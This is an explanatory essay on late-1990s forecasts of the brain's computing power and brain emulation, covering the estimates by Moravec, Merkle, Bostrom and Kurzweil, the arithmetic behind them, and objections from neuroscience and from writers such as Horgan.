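# Doubts from neuroscience about brain-computing estimates and brain emulation around 2000

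## Three claims about brains and computers

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a few technologists tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does. They used that estimate and the rate at which computers were improving to predict when machines would be as capable as people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected computers cheap and fast enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, made similar calculations. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 1999 and added that people would eventually scan brains and run copies of them on computers. Biologists, science writers and some computer scientists replied that the brain is much less like a computer than the calculations assumed, and many of their reasons came from neuroscience.

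The forecasts combined several predictions, and an objection that refutes one can barely affect another. After defining some terms, this section considers the predictions separately.

### Neurons and their signals

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the brain. The forecasters used a round figure of 100 billion for the human brain; Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* gives about 86 billion. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branching fibers that receive signals (the dendrites) and one long fiber that carries signals away (the axon). A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Each neuron has a thousand or more synapses, which makes at least 100 trillion in the whole brain.

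Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, describes the nerve impulse, the signal that runs along an axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 millivolts below the outside. When the cell fires, sodium ions rush in and the inside voltage rises briefly above zero. This disturbance then travels down the axon. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap every millimeter or so, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. When it reaches a synapse, it usually releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses to the receiving cell and makes that cell more or less likely to fire. The crossing takes about a millisecond, which is extremely slow by electronic standards, but the brain compensates by using a huge number of synapses at once.

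The simplest way to turn this into a computing speed is to treat the neuron as an adding device that sums its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. One then counts the synapses and multiplies by how often a signal crosses each. Three doubts from neuroscience concern what such a count leaves out:

- Dendrites may combine signals in complicated ways before the cell fires (dendritic computation), in which case one neuron does the work of many simple adding devices.
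- Chemical signals also change how neurons and synapses respond, often slowly and over many cells at once (neuromodulation), and a diagram of the wiring does not show this.
- Nobody knew the neural code, the rule by which patterns of nerve impulses stand for information, so nobody could say which features of the activity a machine would have to reproduce.

### Operations per second and Moore's law

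A brain-compute estimate gives the number of operations per second (ops) that a computer would need to do what a human brain does, but authors count different operations. Merkle's short paper alone uses several: a signal crossing a synapse, an impulse traveling one millimeter, and an addition of the kind that cells in the eye seem to perform. Moravec counted computer instructions, and his 1998 figure was 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. The published estimates ranged from about 10^12 to 10^17 ops, a difference of five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

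The forecasters used Moore's law to turn an estimate into a date. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Bostrom pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that both statements are about circuit density, not speed, and that the doubling time had varied since. He preferred to read the law as exponential growth in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, after inflation. The law describes an industry trend, not a physical principle, and Bostrom thought it had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Moravec was less cautious. He recalled in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that experienced engineers had written many articles in the mid-1970s warning that progress would soon end, and that it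 then sped up.

When computing power grows exponentially, large errors in the estimate of what the brain requires produce modest errors in the predicted date. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the predicted date three to five years too early, as Bostrom noted. An estimate that is a thousand times too low makes it ten to fifteen years too early. So if neurons are ten times more complicated than Moravec assumed, his forecast is delayed by less than a decade, provided the trend holds that long.

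### Hardware, copies and human-level AI

An exchange in June 1989 already showed why the predictions need to be separated. Merkle had circulated his estimate on a mailing list for people interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician on the list, thought the figure might be off by a factor of ten, but he called that trivia and asked why the number mattered. He objected that a computer of the right speed would still need software, and that somebody would have to know how to connect its parts. Merkle (1989), in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, conceded both points and answered that people would solve both problems, either by copying the brain piece by piece or by working out artificial intelligence for themselves. His reply thus contains separate claims about hardware, copying and AI, each with its own support.

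**Hardware parity** is the point at which an available computer reaches a given brain-compute estimate. Its date depends on which computer and which estimate are used. A government laboratory's supercomputer may get there decades before a $1,000 machine does, and Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the best supercomputers and the machines that AI researchers could use. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops and so had passed Moravec's figure, though he also remarked that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. The same computer was still too slow by a factor of nearly 400 to reach Bostrom's own upper figure of 10^17.

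**Brain emulation.** Emulating a brain means running a model of that particular brain, built from measurements of it, that is accurate enough to reproduce its behavior. Ray's *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* quotes Kurzweil's proposal to copy the brain "connection by connection, synapse by synapse, neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter". Merkle described a similar procedure. Researchers would image the brain with molecular precision, work out what each small region does, duplicate that function, and connect the duplicates in the original arrangement, even if they didn't understand the overall design. His 1989 Xerox report, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, described a complete analysis of the human brain's cell-to-cell connections as "only a few decades away". Neuroscientists now call such a map of neurons and synapses a connectome.

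A computer can match the estimated processing power of a nervous system and still fail to emulate it, as the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s. Moravec's figures come to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, so the worm should need about 0.3 MIPS, less than a workstation of the mid-1980s could deliver. Bostrom's higher figure of a million operations per neuron gives about 300 MIPS, which a fast desktop machine had by 1998. These ratios come from human brains and may not suit worms, but today's computers would be fast enough even if the estimates were far too low. Even so, in 2015 the biologist Michael Hendricks, who studies the worm, cited it as a case against uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*,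 Hayworth defended uploading against him but agreed that the obstacle was how little was known about the way the worm's types of neuron and synapse function. Hayworth, also a neuroscientist, expected that knowledge to come from decades of further experiments, and faster computers would not have supplied it.

**Human-level AI by any route.** This claim is only that people will build a machine with the general abilities of a person. An emulated human brain would count, but so would a program not based on biology. Merkle thought researchers would most likely succeed by combining what they learned about the brain with what they learned from trying to write intelligent programs. Moravec relied on functional replacement, in which a program does the job of a piece of brain without modeling its cells. His main example was the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision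 programs could already approximate its detection of edges and motion. He also cited the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders had not tried to make it think like a human, and they did not need to scan a chess player's brain or explain how chess players think. The example shows that a machine can outplay people at chess without imitating them, but chess is a narrow skill, so the same may not hold for everything people do.

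Bostrom argued more directly that a full theory of the brain is unnecessary. He wanted only its basic principles, chiefly its learning rules and rough initial layout, and expected to use them "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". His evidence was the flexibility of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When experimenters rerouted visual input into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different jobs, he reasoned, the genes probably do not specify a separate intricate design for each, and engineers have less to discover. This is decent evidence about how much is built in at birth, but it does not show what the learning rules are. Bostrom guessed that there might be only two or three. He allowed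 fifteen years for finding out enough, a figure he called a "wild guess".

A working emulation of a human brain would be a human-level AI. But human-level AI need not involve emulation, so proof that a brain cannot be copied would not rule it out. Hardware that matched the brain's computing power would not guarantee either emulation or human-level AI.

The doubters were right, though, that the forecasters saw parity as strong evidence for AI. Moravec argued that robots and programs had improved about as fast as researchers got better computers, and he called computing power the pacing factor. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that Moravec had drawn his examples from chess, image analysis and speech recognition, fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on raw speed. Other fields seemed to depend on how much a program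 knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect those to keep pace with hardware. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but held that under existing conditions speed was what mattered. This dispute is about AI research, so discoveries about dendrites would not settle it.

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Oklahoma, drew similar distinctions. He separated computing power equal to a human's, performance equal to a human's, and computing that resembles a human's. He accepted that the power would probably come someday, was unsure about the performance, and thought an intelligence native to computers would be nothing like ours. His third category is broader than brain emulation, since a machine could think in a human way without being a copy of a particular person.

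### Forecasters and doubters

None of the four forecasters was a neuroscientist. The doubters who addressed them most directly were Donaldson, Ray, the science writer John Horgan and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and none of them was a neuroscientist either. Working neuroscientists such as Christof Koch contributed to the debate mostly through their research on cells and circuits, which both camps cited.

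- 1988: Moravec, a roboticist, published *Mind Children*. By his later account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), it implied a $10,000 computer with human capacity by about 2020 or 2030.
- June 1989: Donaldson, a mathematician, questioned the significance of Merkle's estimate, and Merkle replied.
- August 1989: Merkle, a computer scientist, published the estimate in the newsletter *Foresight Update*.
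- January 1990: Donaldson returned to the subject in the magazine *Cryonics* (1990), with an article on the "real computational problems" of cryonics.
- 1997: Koch, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, published work on single neurons that Bostrom cited as a comparatively serious complication for his own figure.
- 1998: Moravec raised his estimate tenfold and forecast cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.
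- 1998: Anders Sandberg, who later took a doctorate in computational neuroscience, questioned in the peer commentary whether the retina is a fair sample of the brain.
- 1998: Bostrom, a philosopher, forecast sufficient hardware by 2025 at the latest.
- 1999: Kurzweil, an inventor, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with parity at about 2020 and brain scanning to follow.
- 1999: Horgan published *The Undiscovered Mind*, on the failure of the sciences of mind to explain their subject.
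- 2000: Lanier, in *One Half a Manifesto*, argued that software was not improving as hardware was, and doubted that anyone yet knew enough to measure brains against computers.
- 2002: Ray's essay appeared in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a collection of replies to Kurzweil, with the objection that the brain is a chemical organ.

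## How the brain's computing power was calculated

Nobody could measure the brain's computing power directly, so forecasters inferred it from quantities that biologists had measured or estimated, such as the number of synapses, the energy the brain uses and the signals that leave the eye. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, and most of the disagreement is over what to count.

### Counting synapses

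Most estimates used a count of the signals crossing synapses. Merkle took 10^15 synapses and 10 impulses a second, which gives 10^16 synapse operations per second. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, as quoted in Carlsmith's survey *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), used about 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 trillion connections in all, and 200 calculations a second at each connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, the "20 million billion" that Kurzweil gives in Edge's *The Singularity*. Bostrom took 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits of information per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10^17, though he printed it as 10^17.

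| | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Counted per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 |

Merkle's and Kurzweil's estimates agree to within a factor of two only because Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses and Kurzweil assumed a firing rate twenty times as high. Combining the lowest inputs in the table gives 10^15, and combining the highest gives 10^18. The firing rates are probably too high. Carlsmith thought many estimates of this type used rates that were too high, and Bostrom said that his own inputs, if wrong, were more likely too high than too low.

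The estimates also differ in how they convert bits to operations. Bostrom's total is in bits per second, and he counted each bit as one operation. By Carlsmith's account, Robert Freitas's 1996 estimate started from 10 billion neurons, with 1,000 synapses each and 10 firings a second, which he took to be 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers handled numbers in 64-bit blocks, and got about 10^12 operations per second. That division accounts for nearly two of the five orders of magnitude between his estimate and Bostrom's.

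None of these counts includes processing inside the neuron. Bostrom thought a simulation could handle the complicated timing of real neurons if it updated every millisecond instead of every ten, which would multiply his figure by ten, but he left this correction out because his other inputs seemed high. In 2005, Kurzweil made a much larger allowance of 1,000 calculations for each signal crossing a synapse, to cover interactions in the dendrites, and arrived at an upper bound of 10^19 for simulating an individual personality.

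Carlsmith found at least nine published estimates that use the basic method, ranging from about 10^12 to 10^17, and observed that they differ mainly in synapse counts and firing rates. The estimates can't corroborate one another because they all count signals crossing synapses, and if that is the wrong thing to count, they are all wrong.

### Merkle's energy limit

Merkle also estimated the brain's computing power from its energy use rather than its synapse count. Every nerve impulse uses energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how many impulses it can carry. The brain consumes about 25 watts, but Merkle lowered the figure to 10 because a good part of that energy does not go into useful computation.

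Merkle then calculated the energy needed to move an impulse one millimeter along an insulated axon, from one gap in the sheath to the next. The cell membrane stores electric charge, as a capacitor does, and the passing impulse discharges it. The energy stored in a capacitor is half its capacitance times the square of the voltage. He put the capacitance of one gap and the stretch of axon beside it at 9 × 10^-13 farads. He used a voltage of 0.11 volts, which combines the cell's resting voltage of 60 millivolts with another 50 or so from the difference in sodium concentration across the membrane. Each jump therefore takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so a supply of 10 watts, or 10 joules per second, can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

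To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses, which neuroscience texts did not normally give. He estimated it from the time a person takes to recognize an image, about 100 milliseconds. A signal takes a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimeters, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little beyond. That makes one synapse per millimeter, so one jump corresponds to one synapse operation. The energy limit of 2 × 10^15 is a fifth of the figure he got by counting synapses, and Merkle considered the two roughly consistent.

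He thought the energy figure was unlikely to be off by more than a factor of ten. That may be fair for the jumps, but the conversion from jumps to synapse operations is weaker. It includes only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, while a real axon branches and delivers the same impulse to many cells at once. At one synapse per millimeter, a neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses would need a meter of axon, which is probably more than most brain cells have. If synapses sit closer together, the same 10 watts could support more synapse operations, although uninsulated branches also use more energy per millimeter.

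Physics sets a far higher limit. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy a device must dissipate to erase one bit. In 2016 Anders Sandberg, the computational neuroscientist who had commented on Moravec's paper in 1998, applied it to a 20-watt brain and, according to Carlsmith, got about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Sandberg put the minimum energy at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, but the usual formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 at body temperature, which would lower the limit to about 7 × 10^21 operations per second. Merkle's limit is lower because a nerve impulse uses over a million times the theoretical minimum energy to travel one millimeter.

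The thermodynamic limit matters to the doubters' case because it applies whichever parts of the brain do the computing. If proteins inside neurons carried out much unsuspected computation, they would still have to use energy for every bit they erased. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive, but he thought it unlikely that matching the brain would require more computing power than this kind of limit allows.

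### Moravec's retina

Moravec avoided counting synapses. He started from the robot vision programs that approximate the retina's work, measured how much computing they need, and scaled up to the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, sets out the calculation:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each one reports differences in light over space or time in one patch of the image. Moravec counted this as a million detections of edges and motion.
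2. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

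The last step is the weakest because it assumes that all brain tissue does about as much computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

The scaling factor also depends on whether one compares volume or neuron count. Moravec's round figures were 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which lowers the total to 10^12. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By his own account, he had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and got 10^13. His first estimate, in 1974, compared switching operations in brains and in computer circuits and gave about 10^12, a hundredth of his figure about 25 years later. Moravec recalled that people saw the 1974 figure as horribly pessimistic.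 AI researchers at the time had computers of about 1 MIPS, and his adviser John McCarthy held that existing machines were already fast enough for human-level AI.

Merkle also did a retina calculation. Most of the cells that feed the optic nerve compare the light at one spot with the light around it. He allowed 100 additions per comparison and 100 comparisons per second, which gives 10^10 additions per second for the million cells, ten times Moravec's figure for the retina. Textbook counts of the brain's neurons ranged from 10^10 to 10^12, so Merkle multiplied by 100 to 10,000 and got 10^12 to 10^14 for the whole brain. The top of his range equals Moravec's 1998 figure only because Merkle's higher number for the retina offsets his lower scaling factor.

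Moravec thought that computer chess supported the estimate he had calculated from the retina. Deep Blue's chess chips did work equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the two evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's capacity were 10^17 ops, an even match would require an efficiency of about 1/30,000, which is not absurd. Moravec himself rated humans at under a millionth of a MIPS for general calculation, so he accepted that brains can be extremely inefficient at tasks they did not evolve for.

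Other nervous tissue provides better evidence. Carlsmith describes two calculations that Kurzweil published in 2005. One scaled up Lloyd Watts's programs for locating sounds and gave about 10^14 calculations per second for the brain. The other used a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. That simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, which implies 10^15 for a brain of 100 billion. Estimates from three tissues are therefore within a factor of ten of each other. However, all three tissues serve sensation or movement, and nobody had a program that performed the functions of the tissue used for planning or conversation.

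Bostrom expected those other regions to take less computing to replace, if anything. He thought the cortex would contain more redundancy than the retina, because edge detection is a basic task that evolution has probably optimized well. This guess is reasonable, but checking it would require knowing what a given piece of cortex does. Carlsmith gave the retina method less weight than synapse counting, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and partly because it is uncertain how much computing would fully reproduce what the retina does. Some newer neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers, although he considered them weak evidence.

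### The same organ, simulated cell by cell

The neuroscientist John Stevens had estimated the computing needed to simulate a retina in the April 1985 issue of *Byte*, with a very different result. He wrote that simulating 10 milliseconds of a single retinal nerve cell meant solving about 500 simultaneous nonlinear differential equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. Simulating 10 milliseconds of activity in the eye, with its 10 million or more such cells, would take at least 100 years. A participant in an online discussion of Moravec's forecast later quoted the passage.

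A hundred years is about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so matching the eye's speed would take 300 billion Crays. By the Foresight Institute's comparison, Moravec's figure for the retina is only ten times the power of the original Cray-1. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 30 billion. Stevens did not say which Cray model he meant, and a faster one would widen the gap. *Computer History*, an online list of machines, gives 136 million floating-point operations per second for the Cray-1 of 1976 and 400 million for the X-MP of 1983. At those speeds, Stevens's simulation of the retina would need between 4 × 10^19 and 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second.

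Both estimates could be right, because they are for different tasks. Stevens wanted to reproduce all the processing in every cell, while Moravec wanted a program that would produce the same kind of message that the retina sends down the optic nerve. A robot vision program detects edges by comparing neighboring points in an image, and no part of it corresponds to a cell.

Part of the gap may come from the method used to solve the equations. A hundred years for 10 million cells is about five minutes per cell, which on a Cray-1 is some 40 billion operations, or nearly a million for each equation at each step. If a better method needed only 100 operations for each equation at each step, the retina would require 5 × 10^15 ops. That is still five million times Moravec's figure, and the remaining difference comes from simulating the cells at all.

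Moravec intended his figure for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not for simulations of individual neurons. The figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real one, since a neuron can fire as many as 1,000 precisely timed impulses in a second.

This makes his estimate hard to refute with facts about single cells. Even if a neuron is as complicated as Stevens's equations, a short program might still be able to do what a group of a thousand neurons does. But the programmer has to know what the group does, and people had a fair idea of that for the retina but not for most of the brain.

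Bostrom treated 10^14 ops as enough if researchers could replace whole modules of a thousand neurons with efficient code, and 10^17 as necessary if they had to simulate each neuron individually. Even the higher figure assumes strongly simplified neurons. He called it "a good bet" that simple standardized elements would do, but acknowledged that nobody knew how much of a real neuron's detail was essential. He also pointed out that if people can learn to write the efficient modules only by first building a whole artificial brain, they will already have human-level AI by the time they can reduce the computing power it needs.

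Doubts about the complexity of neurons barely affect Moravec's figure directly, but they do matter to someone who wants to copy a brain without understanding it. That person needs a figure closer to Stevens's than to Moravec's.

### What an error costs in years

The table uses Bostrom's two doubling times to convert much larger errors into years as well. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the error.

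| Estimate too low by a factor of | Doublings | Delay if power doubles every 12 months | Delay if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 years | 30 years |
| 30 billion (Stevens against Moravec) | 35 | 35 years | 52 years |

The delays in the table depend on the trend continuing. For a thousandfold error, the extra wait alone could use up the roughly fifteen years for which Bostrom trusted Moore's law. The table's figure for a millionfold error has little value as a forecast.

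The same arithmetic can be used to check Bostrom's own dates. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^17 takes 16 doublings, which gives a date around the start of 2014 at the faster rate and the start of 2022 at the slower one, while Bostrom gave 2015 and 2024. He seems to have used the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, which reproduces both of his dates. Reaching the lower figure of 10^14 takes six doublings, which gives the start of 2004 or 2007, while he gave 2004 and 2008. These differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

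Supercomputers improved roughly on his schedule. Blue Gene/L's 2.6 × 10^14 ops in October 2005 required a doubling about every 13 months. Carlsmith gives about 4 × 10^17 floating-point operations per second for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2020, which exceeds even Bostrom's unrounded figure and implies a doubling about every 15 months since 1997. Carlsmith also lists the V100, a processor that cost about $10,000, at about 10^14, which is Moravec's figure for the brain but at ten times the $1,000 price Moravec expected in the 2020s. Floating-point operations, instructions and bits are not interchangeable, so these comparisons are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

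### How the figure depends on the level of detail

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation that estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain at different levels of biological detail. Carlsmith reports four of their estimates. The last column below shows how much later than Moravec's 10^14 each would be reached if computing power doubles every 12 or 18 months.

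| What the simulation represents | Ops | Years after reaching 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in a network of neural populations | 10^15 | 3 to 5 |
| Individual neurons and their impulses | 10^18 | 13 to 20 |
| Concentrations of chemicals taking part in metabolism | 10^25 | 37 to 55 |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10^43 | 96 to 144 |

Other detailed estimates fall between the second and third rows. Bostrom's extrapolation from the Blue Brain project, a detailed simulation of cortical tissue, came to 2 × 10^19. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins rather than neurons as processors and reached 10^21.

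If a brain emulation needs only neurons and their impulses, the objection that neurons are complicated pushes the forecasts back by a decade or two. If it has to track the chemistry inside cells, the delay is around half a century, even if Moore's law continues to hold. Nobody could say which level of detail was necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at a workshop on brain emulation, and the consensus appeared to lie somewhere between individual neurons and metabolism, levels that differ in computing power by a factor of ten million. Carlsmith suspected that strong selection effects had influenced who attended. He also thought the 10^18 figure was inconsistent with how the roadmap calculated its other entries. The inputs he lists for it multiply to 10^19.

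Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, asked how much computing would be enough to do the tasks a brain does, without necessarily copying the brain. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy and found 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. His range is close to the one Merkle and Bostrom gave in the previous century, but this is weak confirmation because he mostly used the same method of counting signals at synapses. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward lower figures.

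His interviews help explain why the disagreement lasted. Some experts started with simple neuron models that had had some success and asked for evidence that anything more was necessary, while others started with the full biophysical complexity of the cell and wanted proof that simplifying it would lose nothing important. Neuroscientists could not record from all of a neuron's synapses at once and did not know what most circuits were for, so they could supply neither kind of evidence for most of the brain. Experts' answers therefore depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof.

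### What such calculations cannot show

None of these methods gives the minimum computing power for human-level AI. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks could replace the steel, and that many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a program that works differently from a brain might need less computing power, so a high estimate for the brain cannot show that human-level AI is far away.

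A single number for speed also leaves out other things a computer needs, such as memory. Paul Grobstein, a biologist writing on Serendip Studio, was not convinced by Moravec's forecast and questioned his use of instructions processed by a CPU as the basic measure. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at one byte per synapse, or 10^14 bytes in all, and Bostrom argued that speed would be the bottleneck. But Eugene Izhikevich was limited by memory when he later ran a large brain simulation. According to Carlsmith, storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Izhikevich didn't have that much, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

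The estimates also cover only the computation needed to run a finished mind, not to produce one. In modern AI, training a system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. The earlier forecasters did consider learning. Kurzweil acknowledged that the software was more controversial than the hardware. Moravec expected robots to receive programs already trained on factory computers, which he suggested might be supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as a machine that fits in a robot. His forecast of cheap humanlike hardware in the 2020s was for the machine in the robot.

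## What science writers and neuroscientists said about explaining the mind

For *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999), Horgan, a staff writer at Scientific American until 1997, asked leading neuroscientists how well they understood the brain. Most said they understood very little. He did not dispute anyone's synapse count. The book's subtitle is *How the Human Brain Defies Replication, Medication, and Explanation*, but the interviews with neuroscientists are about explanation. They count against the forecasts only if people have to explain a brain before they can copy one or build a machine that matches it.

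### Horgan's case

The book's first chapter is about the "explanatory gap". The philosopher Joseph Levine coined the phrase in 1983 for the failure of physiological theories to explain psychological phenomena. Levine was mainly concerned with conscious experience, but Horgan extended the term to perception, memory, reasoning, emotion and behavior.

The Society for Neuroscience grew from 500 members in 1970 to over 25,000 in 1998. Horgan thought that the field's growth was making the gap harder to close. When he asked Gerald Fischbach, the head of neuroscience at Harvard, to name the field's most important accomplishment, Fischbach said there were too many findings to single one out. For example, researchers had once believed that the neurotransmitter acetylcholine acted on a single type of receptor, the protein on a neuron's surface that a neurotransmitter fits into. They now knew of at least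 ten, and at least fifteen for GABA, a neurotransmitter that inhibits neural activity. Nobody had fitted all these findings into a framework, and Fischbach said the field was not close to a unified view of mental life.

Horgan called this "anti-progress" because each new fact about the brain made it harder to imagine finding something simple behind them all, as Newton, Darwin and the discoverers of DNA's structure had done with the facts in their fields. Eric Kandel of Columbia University, who had worked out some of the molecular changes behind learning in a sea snail, told him much the same. Kandel had revised his standard textbook three times since 1981 to accommodate new findings, but he said neuroscientists still knew nothing about how different brain regions contribute to storing and recalling a memory.

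Horgan also complained that researchers could take the brain apart but had no idea how to put it back together, which he named the Humpty Dumpty dilemma. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. In experiments that began in 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Researchers later learned that separate structures handle form, color and movement. Hubel wrote that the brain must assemble this information for a person to perceive a bouncing red ball, and that nobody knew where or how.

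Brain scanners had made it easy to divide the brain further. Karl Friston, an imaging specialist in London, thought researchers needed a catalog of which regions become active in which tasks, but he complained that they neglected the connections between regions. Rodolfo Llinás of New York University compared the use of scans in psychiatry to phrenology, an old pseudoscience that assigned mental traits to separate patches of the brain. Both men were criticizing how their colleagues interpreted images of whole regions, so their criticisms do not apply to the synapse counts behind the brain-compute estimates or to the microscopic imaging with which Merkle proposed to copy a brain.

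Wiesel thought it was foolish of Congress to name the 1990s the Decade of the Brain, because comprehending the brain would take "at least a century, maybe even a millennium". He added that scientists still did not understand how *C. elegans* works. Biologists already had that worm's wiring diagram, so his remark implied that a map of a brain's connections would not be enough to understand it.

Some of the people Horgan interviewed were more hopeful. Patricia Goldman-Rakic of Yale showed him recordings from monkeys that had learned to watch a light flash, wait a few seconds, and then look at where it had been. Some neurons in the frontal cortex kept firing during the wait, and she took this to be how cells hold information in mind. Horgan said he could not see how to get from firing rates to memory and thought. She replied that the explanatory gap was in his head. Her recordings help explain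 short-term memory, which requires a signal that outlasts the stimulus, but they do not show how the circuit keeps the signal going. Joseph LeDoux, who studied fear in rats, agreed that neuroscience had no unifying theory but doubted that it needed one. He thought researchers might do well with many small theories, such as a theory of anxiety without a theory of mental illness.

### Does replication require an explanation?

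Horgan discussed artificial intelligence in a separate chapter, "Artificial Common Sense". According to Nathaniel Lehrman's *Review of John Horgan's "The Undiscovered Mind"*, Horgan argued there that chess programs had succeeded, but attempts to build a general intelligence comparable to a person's, or even a child's or an animal's, had failed completely, partly because researchers disregarded emotion. Horgan put the book's thesis more mildly in a later journal article, also titled *The Undiscovered Mind*. He wrote that there had been little progress in understanding the mind, reproducing its properties or treating its disorders, especially compared with what enthusiasts had claimed.

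This was a fair description of AI in 1999, but it could not show why the attempts had failed. Moravec, who blamed slow computers, would also have expected no general AI by then, so testing his explanation against Horgan's would require faster machines.

Horgan's better argument is in his final chapter, reprinted as *The Future of Mind-Science* (Horgan 2001). He lists machines that equal and surpass human intelligence among the results that optimists think inevitable, and compares them with fusion power and a cure for cancer. Physicists understood the principles of fusion by the 1930s and soon designed bombs that used them, but they never built the cheap, clean reactors that had seemed sure to follow. Cancer researchers learned a great deal about how tumors arise without finding a cure.

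These are good reasons not to call human-level AI inevitable, but in each case scientists understood something and still could not engineer it. If understanding something isn't enough to build it, it may not be necessary either, and then the lack of a theory of the mind is weak evidence that nobody will build an intelligent machine. Horgan nearly conceded this when he suggested that mind-scientists think of themselves as engineers, who look for whatever helps with a problem and don't insist on a final truth. An AI researcher could take that advice and ignore the explanatory gap.

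The two halves of Horgan's case affect brain emulation differently. An accurate copy of every part of a brain and every connection would combine color with movement just as the original does, whether or not anyone knew how. So the Humpty Dumpty dilemma does not in principle prevent copying a brain. It is a bigger problem for functional replacement, which depends on knowing what each region does.

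The acetylcholine receptors Fischbach mentioned are a bigger problem for anyone trying to copy a brain. He used them to illustrate the lack of a unified theory, but even copying a brain without a theory requires knowing how each type of part behaves. Ten types of receptor could mean ten sets of measurements where biologists once expected one. Understanding the brain would also help with repairs. If the copy malfunctioned, somebody would have to find the faulty part among trillions, which is hard without knowing what the circuit is for.

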